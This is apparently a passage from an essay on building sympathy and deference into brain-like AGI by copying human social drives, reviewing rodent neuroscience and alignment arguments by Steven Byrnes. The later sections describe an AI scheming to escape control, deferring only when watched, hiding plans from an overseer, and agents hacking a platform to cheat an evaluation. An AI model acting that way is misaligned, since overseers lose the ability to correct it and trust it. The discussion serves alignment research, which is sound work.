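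Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which the cortex also learns from experience that smiling goes with pleasure. If Heyes is right, programmers could write fewer innate responses to faces and voices, but they would have to raise the system among people who responded to its feelings. Catching a feeling also doesn't always make someone kind, since a person upset by a crying baby may only want to leave the room.

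One of Byrnes's readers used Heyes's work to make a stronger claim, suggesting that infants absorb the idea that hidden objects still exist from a culture that takes it for granted, and that they might absorb kindness the same way, without any reward. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks seem to understand hidden objects without having met another animal. He also argued that in every culture, it has occurred to someone to be mean. People can always choose to be unkind, so something must make them want to be kind.

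Byrnes thinks people imitate others because they want to. A child who sees someone take an apple from a cupboard might do the same because the child already wanted an apple. A child who takes up skateboarding because the popular children do it has acquired a new desire, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. The reader conceded the general point and agreed that humans differ from LLMs in this respect, but still suspected that culture helps shape the drives themselves.

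Another reader proposed that people learn that hurting others rarely benefits them, and gradually come to regard it as wrong. Byrnes objected that people don't moralize other sensible habits. For example, using a bookmark is nearly always a good idea, but nobody feels guilty about not using one in a fragile book. The reader replied that people moralize the habits that others teach them in moral terms, and that people who moralize these habits are easier to trust.

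That helps to explain which habits become moral rules, but not why moral teaching influences children so strongly. Byrnes attributes this to an innate tendency to take pride in following the norms of people one admires, which is part of what he calls Approval Reward. An AGI without this tendency could learn every human norm, including norms about obeying an overseer, and treat them all as facts about how people behave. If he is right, engineers who wanted culture to teach either kindness or deference would still have to build in the wish for approval, and also control which people the system interacted with while it was learning.

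## How much neuroscience knows about the circuits on each side

All of these theories make claims about real brains, and laboratories can test some of those claims, mostly in mice, rats and voles. To copy a drive, a programmer would want to know which cells are involved, whether they cause the behaviour, and the rule that determines what activates them and how much reward results. Neuroscientists have become good at finding the cells and showing what they cause, but they usually don't know the rule.

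Neuroscientists' most powerful tool is optogenetics. They use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch those neurons on or off through an optical fibre. They can also add a protein that glows when a neuron is active, or stain slices of brain for c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. Glowing or stained cells were active during a behaviour but may not have caused it.

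### Parenting

Much of a mouse's parental behaviour depends on neurons that contain the signalling molecule galanin and sit in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front of the hypothalamus. According to the review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, destroying these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes. Stimulating them in virgin males, which usually attack pups, suppressed the attacks.

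*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) found that the galanin neurons form largely separate pools, each sending signals to a different part of the brain. The researchers switched on three of these pools in virgin females and males, using roughly ten animals of each sex per test.

- **Movement area of the midbrain:** Both sexes groomed pups more, and fewer males attacked them. The animals did not work any harder to reach the pups.
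- **Ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine in the reward system:** The animals climbed over a barrier to reach the pups more often, but treated them no better. Virgin males still attacked pups after climbing over.
- **Medial amygdala:** Parenting hardly changed, but males fought less with male intruders.

A mouse can want to be near a pup without being inclined to treat it well. Similarly, an engineer who copied only the dopamine pathway might build a machine that seeks people out but has no inclination to treat them well.

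In virgin females, switching off the first of these pools reduced grooming and switching off the second reduced barrier-crossing, while switching off the third did not change how the females treated intruders. This is strong causal evidence that the first two pools contribute to parenting.

The recordings are less informative about reward. The neurons that project to the dopamine area showed no significant change in activity during parenting, although in 4 of 12 mice they responded weakly when the animal entered the nest. A programmer copying the drive would need to know when the reward arrives and how large it is, which the recordings leave unclear.

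The galanin neurons also receive direct input from more than 20 brain areas. Which inputs are active depends on whether the animal is a mother, a father or a virgin female. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* reports that artificially activating an upstream group of hypothalamic neurons in mothers with no pups present raised the share of active parenting neurons from 7.7% to 48.1%. This helps show how the circuit turns on, but leaves open how the brain recognizes a pup.

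### Attachment

Prairie voles, unlike mice, form lasting bonds with their mates. Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain, long seemed to be the key to this bonding. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer a familiar male to a stranger, and adding a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this.

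Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by editing the gene for the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which oxytocin was thought to act. They bred three lines of voles with no working receptor, housed each vole with a mate for seven days, and let it choose between the mate and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with the strangers.

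Mothers without the receptor also gave birth to live pups and raised some of them to weaning, although the pups weighed less than normal. Males from one line did not show the usual extra aggression toward strangers.

At least two explanations could reconcile this with the drug experiments. The drugs may have affected other receptors too, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another way to bond. Berendzen and colleagues saw no increase in oxytocin or the related hormone vasopressin, but could not rule out subtler compensation.

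A follow-up suggests that the oxytocin receptor helps voles bond but isn't essential. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, as 37 voles met and bonded with mates. Females without the receptor investigated a new male less than normal females did, while males without it investigated a new female more than normal males did. Once the females without the receptor had bonded, their accumbens responses to their partners resembled those of normal voles. The same laboratory had earlier found that voles without the receptor take longer to form a preference for a partner.

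Anyone who built artificial attachment around the oxytocin receptor before 2023 would therefore have copied a part that voles don't need to form attachments. The experiments also don't show how a vole's brain singles out one individual, which a designer would need to know to control whom a machine becomes attached to.

### The need for company

The closest thing to a reward rule comes from research on loneliness. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister. The effect stopped growing after five days, and one hour together was enough to satisfy the need for company.

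The researchers found two groups of neurons in the preoptic area. The first was active while the mouse was alone and became inactive when company arrived. Activating this group made mice that already had company seek more. Mice also avoided the chamber where it was activated, so the activity was probably unpleasant. The second group became active when the mouse was reunited with company. Activating it reduced the need for company, and mice preferred the chamber where it was activated. Most neurons in the second group are inhibitory, and they connect directly to neurons in the first.

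Liu and colleagues point out that pairs of opposing groups of neurons also control hunger, thirst and sleep. This somewhat supports Byrnes's guess that his friend-or-enemy parameter consists of two groups that inhibit each other, but it doesn't show that the parameter exists.

They also found evidence that touch is the main sense that satisfies a mouse's need for company. A mouse separated from its sisters for three days by a perforated divider could hear and smell them, yet it became as lonely as a mouse kept alone. Blind mice and mice that couldn't detect pheromones behaved normally, but a drug that dulled touch made the need last longer after a reunion.

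The rule might look roughly like this:

reward = need before contact − need after contact

Need rises when nothing touches the mouse, levels off after about five days, and falls with touch. One hour of touch cancels five days without it, so on average need falls about 120 times as fast as it builds up. The formula is a guess at the computation, and Liu and colleagues did not test it. In one experiment, inhibiting the reunion neurons did not prolong the need, which complicates the formula. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of these neurons, or that another mechanism also signals that the mouse has had enough.

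If the rule is roughly right, a lonely mouse's need for company can be reduced without other mice. The researchers let lonely mice run through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, and 30 crossings reduced their need for company, while a bare tunnel had no effect. The cloth quieted more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons recorded and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion neurons.

A drive to seek soft touch works well enough for a mouse in a nest, where anything soft is usually another mouse. A capable machine with the same drive could satisfy it with fabric. The drive neuroscientists understand best is one Byrnes sees little reason to give an AGI.

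### Comforting someone in pain

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment more relevant to sympathy, described in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*. They injected a mouse with a painful component of bee venom in the back of the neck, where it couldn't lick itself, and returned it to a cagemate. The cagemate groomed the injected mouse and licked the injury. It did so less when the injection also contained a local anaesthetic, which suggests that it was responding to the other mouse's pain.

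The helper seems to become distressed too. Mice that could see an injured cagemate through a divider but couldn't touch it had higher stress hormone levels than mice that could groom it. A drug that blocked part of the helper's stress response reduced its grooming.

Geng and colleagues traced a causal chain from vasopressin neurons in the hypothalamus to a group of neurons in the central amygdala and on to the ventral tegmental area. Destroying the amygdala neurons reduced grooming. Switching them on made mice groom a cagemate immediately, even if it was healthy. If the cagemate was injured, the mice licked its wound. With no other mouse there, they still made licking movements. Mice bred to lack oxytocin comforted their cagemates normally.

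At least three reward rules could fit these results. The helper might get reward when the other mouse's pain eases, when its own stress eases, or from grooming itself, whatever the effect. In a small cage, all three rules produce much the same behaviour. In a machine that could leave, the second rule would reward walking away from someone in pain, and the third would reward grooming people who were well.

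The chain is therefore evidence that ancient brain regions can make one animal respond to another's distress by helping, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to copy sympathy. But it doesn't show whose suffering the reward depends on, and it doesn't test Byrnes's idea that the brain briefly ignores the body's own signals to read someone else's feelings. If anything, these mice appear to share the distress in their own bodies for many minutes.

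Comforting may have evolved from parenting. In a talk abstract published by Peking University, Fangmiao Sun reports that grooming distressed adults and caring for pups use partly overlapping neurons in the preoptic area and the same route to the ventral tegmental area. If comforting did evolve from parenting, evolution reused an existing drive, and an engineer might be able to do the same.

### Freeing a trapped rat

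Rats sometimes open a door to free a trapped companion, possibly to relieve the other rat or to gain a playmate. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but generally not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped that strain and not their own. Experience therefore seems to affect which animals a rat will help, much as it would in Byrnes's account of the friend-or-enemy parameter.

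In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) used a divider to keep the two rats apart after the door opened, so that freeing the trapped rat did not provide a playmate. Over 12 daily sessions, 5 of 8 rats regularly freed a cagemate, 4 of 8 freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, and none of 8 learned to open an empty trap. Rats that had often opened the door were more likely to open it again, so opening it was apparently rewarding.

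The lack of favouritism is surprising, but groups of eight are too small to show that favouritism had disappeared. Rats also got faster at freeing cagemates over the sessions, but not clearly faster at freeing strangers. A second experiment provides stronger evidence, since 31 of 56 rats became regular helpers and the share was again similar for cagemates and strangers.

Ruzal and colleagues then used a drug-controlled switch to reduce activity in the accumbens. The rats became less friendly but did not stop helping. Their desire for company and their tendency to free a trapped rat therefore depend at least partly on different brain areas. c-Fos staining also revealed activity in sensory areas, the frontal cortex and the insula, but it can't show which of these areas caused the helping.

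*Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest* attributes mice's habit of freeing trapped cagemates to an interest in the tube rather than a motive to help. The empty trap in the newer experiment makes this explanation less likely for Ruzal's rats, though a live animal could make a trap more interesting to investigate.

In another experiment, from 2015, Cristina Márquez and colleagues let rats choose between feeding only themselves and feeding a partner as well. The rats tended to feed the partner, but this depended on the partner showing that it wanted the food. That looks like sensitivity to another animal's wishes, although the researchers did not identify a circuit that detects them.

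### Reviving an unconscious mouse

In 2025, several laboratories reported that mice try to revive unconscious companions. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice repeatedly tugged an anaesthetized cagemate's tongue with their teeth. The cagemate woke sooner than mice left alone. Switching on a pathway from the thalamus to the accumbens increased the tugging, and inhibiting the pathway reduced it.

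Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described similar behaviour in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*. ScienceAlert reports that mice pulled out the other animal's tongue in half of all cases. OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025) reports that oxytocin neurons help to activate the behaviour. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) found that mice become distressed when they encounter an unconscious companion, and that this distress prompts the rescue.

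Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, doubts that the mice intend to revive anyone. In the experiment he examined, mice worked on the mouths of unconscious and dead mice, which lay on their backs, but mostly left alone the sleeping mice, which lay on their bellies. He suggests that the odd posture and open mouth triggered an inborn tendency to groom the face and remove debris. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the bystanders did not work on the mouths of dead mice, which would count against his explanation if those mice also lay on their backs.

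His explanation makes the mice's behavior seem less altruistic, but also easier to program. Reacting to a strange posture requires only a crude detector, which the brainstem could contain and ordinary code could imitate. The detector would also respond to people who are lying down but unharmed, such as sunbathers.

Sun, Wu and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, found that activity in the medial amygdala reflects whether another mouse is unresponsive. Sympathy requires this kind of signal about someone else's condition, but this one is very different from a signal that a friend is embarrassed.

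### Faces and approval

Byrnes's circuit starts with innate detectors for other people. Human newborns tend to turn toward face-like patterns, which is good evidence that they have some visual preference before much learning. The origin of that preference is less certain.

Byrnes's first guess is the superior colliculus, the visual area in the brainstem. In monkeys, neurons there respond more strongly to faces than to other objects within about a twentieth of a second. But in 2024, Richard Krauzlis's laboratory at the US National Eye Institute found that this preference depends on signals passing through the visual cortex. If that is also true of newborns, the detector might not be independent of the learned system it is supposed to train. However, the monkeys were adults who had been seeing faces for years, so the result doesn't show what their brains could do at birth.

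In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes criticizes the methods of some studies in this area and proposes a way to search for his "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Researchers would find one detector, such as the one for faces, trace where its signals go, and study each destination in turn. This experiment is feasible in an animal, but it depends on finding the detector first.

There seems to be no direct evidence of a circuit for approval-seeking. Researchers can measure whether a mouse approaches, grooms or bites another mouse, but these behaviors don't show whether it wants the other mouse to think well of it. People can report wanting approval, but surgeons rarely have a medical reason to put electrodes deep in their brains.

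*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites a few cases in which electrical stimulation in the midbrain and hypothalamus produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. Shame is close to what the loss of approval feels like, so these cases make it more plausible that these evolutionarily old brain regions take part in approval-seeking. They don't show which thoughts normally trigger the feeling, and an electrode can also affect fibres passing through from elsewhere.

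### Submission

Fewer laboratory findings bear on deference, and most of them concern fighting and fear. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* describes a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that causes attacks when activated, even on an inanimate object. Silencing these neurons reduces attacks on intruders. Kohl and colleagues reduced fighting between males by manipulating the parenting neurons that project to the medial amygdala. Either result might help someone design a less aggressive machine, but such a machine would not necessarily follow instructions.

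Researchers often measure rank by putting two mice head to head in a narrow tube and seeing which one backs out. In 2017, Hailan Hu's laboratory stimulated neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of low-ranking mice, which then pushed forward and beat higher-ranking mice. Mice that won repeatedly this way tended to keep their higher rank afterwards. This is causal evidence about which mouse yields, but the neurons are in the cortex, and they seem to affect effort and persistence more than respect.

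Other work deals with the aftermath of losing. In 2024, Takuya Osakada, Dayu Lin and colleagues found that mice quickly learn to avoid an animal that has beaten them, and that this learning depends on oxytocin acting on cells in the hypothalamus. (The same chemical that appears in stories about love also helps a mouse remember a bully.)

A submissive animal stops what it is doing when a particular individual objects, which is part of what designers want from deference. But it stops to avoid being hurt, so it has good reason to carry on when nobody is watching. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues showed that when a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food, the subordinate preferred the piece its rival couldn't see.

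An AGI that deferred out of fear would behave well under supervision but look for ways to escape it. It would also stop deferring once it had nothing to fear from its overseer, which is when designers would need its deference most. Copying submission would therefore reproduce much of the problem that corrigibility is meant to solve.

### Prestige

People also defer without being threatened. In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, in which a person gets deference by force or threat, from prestige, in which people defer freely to someone skilled because they want to learn from them. Learners stay close to the expert, watch and copy them, and offer favours in return.

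Byrnes thinks a drive to be liked and admired leads people to seek prestige, and he suspects that a separate drive to be feared leads them to seek dominance. Both drives would explain why someone wants status. To build deference, an engineer would need the circuit in the person who defers, and there is even less evidence about that circuit than about approval-seeking.

Deference based on prestige comes closer than submission to accepting correction without fear. A young violinist lets her teacher interrupt her, and may be grateful for it, because the teacher plays better than she does. If people defer mainly to learn, their deference should weaken as they overtake their teachers, and an AGI could overtake its overseer in almost everything. People sometimes still respect teachers they have surpassed, so the weakening isn't inevitable, but nobody has identified what sustains that respect.

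Prestige also tends to spread beyond the skill that earned it, as when people take a famous athlete's advice on medicine. A designer might welcome this if the overseer had the prestige, but it would also make the system responsive to anyone else who impressed it.

A trained sheepdog may be a better precedent than either. It stops a chase it enjoys at a whistle from someone it need not fear. However, the dog learned this through months of training, and a breeder can choose the most trainable puppies without specifying how their brains differ. A programmer has to specify that difference. Sheepdogs also don't have to accept being switched off or avoid manipulating their owners' judgment, and they do manipulate their owners when they beg for food.

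### Atlases of cell types

New tools are making the search easier. Single-cell sequencing measures which genes are active in each cell, which lets researchers sort millions of cells into types. Related methods show where each type sits in the brain. The first complete cell atlases of the mouse brain, published in 2023, contain thousands of types.

Chen and Macosko point out that most of this variety lies deep in the brain. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist largely of many copies of the same few cell types, with modest local variations. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain far fewer neurons but many more cell types.

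They describe this with a power law:

number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵏ

They found that k is well below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the deep ones. As a made-up example, if k were 0.3, a region with twice as many neurons would have about 1.2 times as many types. If k were 1.2, it would have about 2.3 times as many.

Chen and Macosko explain this by proposing that learning regions grow by repeating one general-purpose design, whereas innate behaviours each need special circuitry. This fits Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems, but they thank him for inspiring the idea, so it isn't an independent endorsement. However, they report that several atlases of the mouse brain converged on the same pattern.

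The finding is mixed news for engineers. It suggests that the reward function is a large collection of separate rules, and Chen and Macosko warn that researchers can't count on shared principles to make sense of them all. But many of these cells have nothing to do with motives. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing, which an AGI wouldn't need. Liu and colleagues also found a similarity between loneliness and hunger, which suggests that some designs recur.

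A human brain atlas published in 2023 sorted more than three million cell nuclei into 461 broad clusters and over 3,000 finer ones. A 2025 atlas of the human hypothalamus covered more than 400,000 cells. These atlases give researchers places to look for a friend-or-enemy circuit, but they don't show what each cell does. Chen and Macosko call the deep regions "vast and still largely unmapped".

### Wiring maps

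A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers usually cut brain tissue into very thin slices, image them with an electron microscope, and use software to follow each cell from slice to slice. In 2024, researchers finished mapping an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of roughly one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections.

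A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the MICrONS block, and a human brain is a couple of thousand times larger than a mouse brain. Estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse brain have run into billions of dollars, although several groups are working on much cheaper methods. Because the cost depends heavily on volume, researchers interested only in innate drives could save money by starting with the hypothalamus and brainstem. The MICrONS block is from the cortex, which on Byrnes's account is the part from which a programmer would learn least about reward.

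### From a map to a reward rule

Even a perfect map of a circuit's wiring would not fully explain what the circuit does. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and they still can't predict everything the worm does from it.

One difficulty is that the same brain area can serve several purposes. The review *Parenting* notes that every brain area known to affect parental care is also critical for other behaviour. The ventromedial hypothalamus, which contains the attack neurons, also affects appetite and sex, so a connection into it could serve any of these functions.

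The same wiring can also behave differently in different animals. Kohl and colleagues found that parenting neurons receive mostly similar connections in male and female mice, but that different inputs become active in mothers, fathers and virgin females. Hormones and experience probably account for much of the difference, and neither is easy to infer from a wiring diagram. Such a diagram can also leave out chemical signals. A map of Geng and colleagues' chain would show that the hypothalamus connects to the amygdala, but not that the signal depends on vasopressin and its receptor.

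To work out the rule a circuit follows, researchers have to vary what the animal senses, record how the cells respond, and check what the animal learns as a result. Liu and colleagues did much of this by removing vision, smell and touch in turn and then offering a cloth substitute. Nobody has done the equivalent for sympathy in people, where the input would include a friend's tone of voice, what she said, and everything the listener knows about her.

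A programmer may not need all of this biology. Chen and Macosko compare the brain's deep regions to the reward function of AlphaZero, a chess program that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Someone could write a usable rule for sympathy without knowing which receptor carries the signal, just as AlphaZero's programmers didn't need to study how chess players' neurons fire. The biology matters most for deciding which variables belong in the rule and for checking that the rule produces kindness.

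### From rodents to people

Results don't always carry over even between closely related rodents. Liu and colleagues closely studied two mouse strains, and only one sought out soft cloth when lonely. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in their reward circuits than montane voles, which are not monogamous, so an engineer copying a vole's circuit would have to choose which species to copy.

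Some of the layout seems to carry over to primates. Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, found that part of the medial preoptic area is involved in how well marmosets tolerate infants in their care. *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors* describes the area as a hub for parental care in several mammals. Humans probably share at least some of this layout.

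Evidence from humans is mostly indirect. Neuroscience News' *Brain Region Found to Regulate Social Generosity* describes patients with a rare disease that damages the basolateral amygdala. In money games, they were as generous to close friends as other people were, but more selfish toward acquaintances and strangers. The damaged region therefore seems to adjust generosity to the relationship, which is part of what a friend-or-enemy parameter would have to do. But the patients had lived with the damage for years, and their generosity toward friends shows that the region isn't the only source of generosity.

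The detectors are probably the parts of a drive that differ most between species, since mice rely on touch and smell where people use faces and speech. Programmers can replace the detectors anyway, but they can't as easily replace the step that makes another individual's happiness rewarding, and no experiment has isolated that step in any species.

These gaps matter most to designers who plan to copy a drive, including those who would build deference from the wish for approval. Nobody seems to have found the circuit for that wish in any animal. Designers who engineer deference from scratch don't need to fill these gaps.

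| Function | Main species | What researchers have shown | What a programmer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Mouse | Cell types and causal circuits for grooming and for seeking out pups | What identifies a pup, and when reward arrives |
| Attachment | Prairie vole | Bonds form without the oxytocin receptor, though more slowly | How the brain picks out one partner |
| Need for company | Mouse | Cell types, a causal circuit, the main sensory signal and the outline of a rule | The exact rule, and what satisfies the need in people |
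| Comforting | Mouse | A causal circuit from hypothalamus to amygdala to reward system | Whether reward depends on the other's distress or the helper's |
| Freeing a companion | Rat | Helping without later contact, even with the accumbens quieted | The circuit that causes it |
| Reviving a companion | Mouse | Causal circuits for tugging the tongue | Whether the trigger is unconsciousness or an odd posture |
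| Detecting faces | Human, monkey | An early preference in newborns and fast responses in the monkey brainstem | A detector that works without the cortex |
| Approval-seeking | Human | Stimulation deep in the brain can produce shame | Cell types, circuit and rule |
| Submission and rank | Mouse | Causal circuits for yielding and for avoiding a victor | Deference that doesn't depend on fear |
| Deference to prestige | Human | A theory of why people defer to the skilled | Cell types, circuit and rule |
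| Accepting correction from someone less able | No clear example | Nothing at the level of circuits | Everything |

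## How a reward signal could find the right concepts in a learned mind

A programmer who knew the exact rule behind sympathy would still have to solve the grounding problem, because applying the rule requires finding "this person is in pain" among the system's unlabelled concepts. Deference has the same problem. One way to avoid it would be to reward the system's visible actions and ignore its thoughts.

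### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) defines a "behaviorist" reward as one that depends only on the system's visible actions and the state of the world. The term comes from the school of psychology that rejected talk of thoughts and feelings. Almost every reward in the technical literature is behaviorist, including a game score, a press of an overseer's button, and a rating of a chatbot's answer by a second model trained on human judgments.

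A programmer could write a simple reward signal for either drive. For sympathy, the code might add a point when a camera detects a smile and subtract one when a microphone picks up crying. For deference, it might subtract a point whenever the system visibly keeps working after its overseer tells it to stop.

Byrnes objects that a penalty for lying is, in practice, a penalty for lying and getting caught. No reward function catches every lie, so the learner gradually settles on "don't get caught", which predicts the penalties better than "don't lie". Both drives have this weakness. A system that earns points for smiles can force people to smile, or alter them so that they smile more. A system that loses points for ignoring a stop order can stop where the overseer is looking and carry on elsewhere. Byrnes expects a capable system with any reward of this type to scheme, that is, to act cooperative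 while looking for a chance to escape control.

Designers could offer the system fake opportunities to misbehave and punish it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still walk out, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail without making him like prison. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, while an AI at the start of training wants nothing in particular. But training will give it other desires, and a secret copy of itself with money and computers would help it satisfy nearly all of them.

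A second hope is that learners prefer simple rules, and that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that if MuZero can learn to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue, an AGI can learn to follow the rules except when it won't be caught. He grants that AI assistants might help people catch more misbehaviour, but does not accept that this would stop the AGI from wanting to misbehave.

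In 2025 he also had to explain why chatbots trained on human ratings weren't plotting coups. He said this training was too weak to be the source of their abilities, and that heavier reinforcement learning might have worse results. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. They were language models, so the incident is only indirect evidence about brain-like AGI, but his argument predicts this sort of behaviour.

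### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking. Byrnes believes any safe reward function will need this feature, but he doesn't think it is enough to make a reward safe. A curiosity reward has it, for example, and he thinks curiosity makes an AGI harder to align.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the advantage with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a button each day. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from catching HIV, so he presses it. The offers get worse until, on day ten, pressing the button would vaporize a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out, but he would refuse, because the thought of the aliens suffering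 is as immediately unpleasant to him as stubbing his toe. A behaviour-only reward would not penalise such an act if it stayed secret.

A sympathy drive that worked this way would give negative reward whenever the system thought "this person is in pain". A deference drive would do so whenever the system thought "my overseer would want to stop me" and carried on anyway. The system could hide what it was doing from her, but hiding it would not remove the penalty. (It could still try not to think about her, which is also a weakness of Sympathy Reward.)

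Byrnes admits he hasn't fully explained how his argument about getting caught fails for rewards like these. The argument can fail only if the reward rule picks out the right thought. Otherwise the system can learn to think in ways the rule misses, much as it could learn to act where a camera isn't pointing.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three ways to label a learned concept so that a reward rule can use it. Designers can copy biology and use the agent's own feelings as labels, look for the concept inside the trained system, or build it in by hand. Byrnes had human emotions in mind, but designers can also try each method on the concept of an overseer's wishes.

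### Labels from the agent's own feelings

The biological method is the one Byrnes proposes for sympathy, in which a predictor trained on the agent's own feelings also responds, more weakly, to someone else's. In the example from *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the feeling is a cringe at being punched in the stomach. If the thoughts "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" share four of ten equally important units, watching him get punched produces 40% of the cringe. (The numbers are invented.)

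Signals from the agent's own body label the concept of pain, so no programmer has to search for it. But this requires the AGI to have feelings of its own. A robot could have a damage signal, but a program that designs solar cells has no body to damage, so its designers would have to invent one or find a substitute. A crude substitute might cover too few feelings. For example, a system whose only discomfort was a low battery would have little basis for understanding someone's grief.

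The thought "my overseer would want to stop me" is harder to label. No bodily sensation obviously corresponds to who the overseer is or what she would want, so designers would have to find other training signals.

Imprinting could help the system identify its overseer. A gosling learns to follow whatever suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that during those hours a crude detector in its brain signals "mother" when something vaguely mother-like comes into view, and a predictor learns what that particular thing looks like, then permanently stops learning. Programmers could do the same for an overseer, but they would need a much better detector, because goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. The system would then have a known internal signal for "this is the overseer", but not for what she wanted.

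For the wish to stop something, the nearest thing to a feeling may be the system's own experience of stopping things. Suppose the system supervises some simpler programs and can halt any that go wrong. A known line of code issues each halt command, so a predictor can learn which thoughts accompany it. Later the system sees its overseer frown at a screen and reach for the keyboard. If its concept of her decision overlaps with its concept of its own, the predictor responds weakly, as it does to someone else's punch. This is speculative, and the signal would indicate only that she wanted to stop something, which might not be the system.

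Her actual stop orders are a more direct source of labels. A predictor could learn which of the system's thoughts tend to come before one, but it would run into the problem of getting caught again. Take 200 harmful plans, of which the overseer sees half:

| | Plans she sees in full | Plans she never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 100 | 100 |
| Plans she orders the system to stop | 95 | 0 |

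If the predictor learns from all 200 of these invented cases, it will treat secrecy as a strong sign that no order is coming. The deference drive would then reward hiding things from her.

Byrnes's theory of compassion suggests a remedy. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that people learn what compassion responds to when others are physically present and don't unlearn it when others are absent, which is how he can care about aliens he has never seen. Designers could let the predictor learn only from plans that the overseer has examined in full. None of those plans would be hidden from her, so the training would give the predictor no basis for rating hidden plans more favorably. When the system later considered a hidden plan, the predictor would estimate whether she would stop it if she saw it.

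That is close to the thought the designers wanted to label. The method would miss any harm she couldn't recognize from looking at a plan, and the designers would need to be sure she had seen everything. But it suggests that the lack of a bodily signal is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because engineers can sometimes create a training signal from an event.

### Looking for the concept inside the system

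Byrnes tentatively prefers the second method for emotions. The system would watch many people, perhaps on YouTube, until it learned concepts that helped it predict their feelings. The programmers would then find and label those concepts, and the system wouldn't have to feel pain itself.

The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. Researchers record the activity while the network processes some examples that involve a concept and some that don't. They then fit a formula such as:

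score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activities of n units in the network. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when the concept is present and low otherwise. A programmer could feed the score directly into a reward function.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes need carefully chosen examples of a well-defined concept. If every example of pain comes from a hospital, a probe for pain may respond to hospitals instead. Probes also detect correlations, so the features they find may not drive the network's behaviour. *Plan for mediocre alignment* (Byrnes, 2023) similarly warns that a programmer who thinks they have located the concept of "human flourishing" may have found the concept of a person saying those words, possibly in a YouTube video.

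For pain, programmers can rule out many of these mistakes by varying the examples. They can compare real cases, such as film of an injury, a letter about toothache and a friend who has gone quiet from pain, with an actor pretending to be hurt and a dictionary entry for "pain". Activity that appears in the real cases but not the others is probably related to pain.

The concept of what the overseer wants is harder to separate from related concepts. "She would want to stop me", "she is about to stop me" and "she would be annoyed" are usually true at the same time. To distinguish them, the programmers need cases in which she would object but never finds out. Nobody has recorded her reaction in such cases, so the programmers would have to construct them, show her each plan afterwards, and use her answer as the label.

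### What the tools could do by the end of 2026

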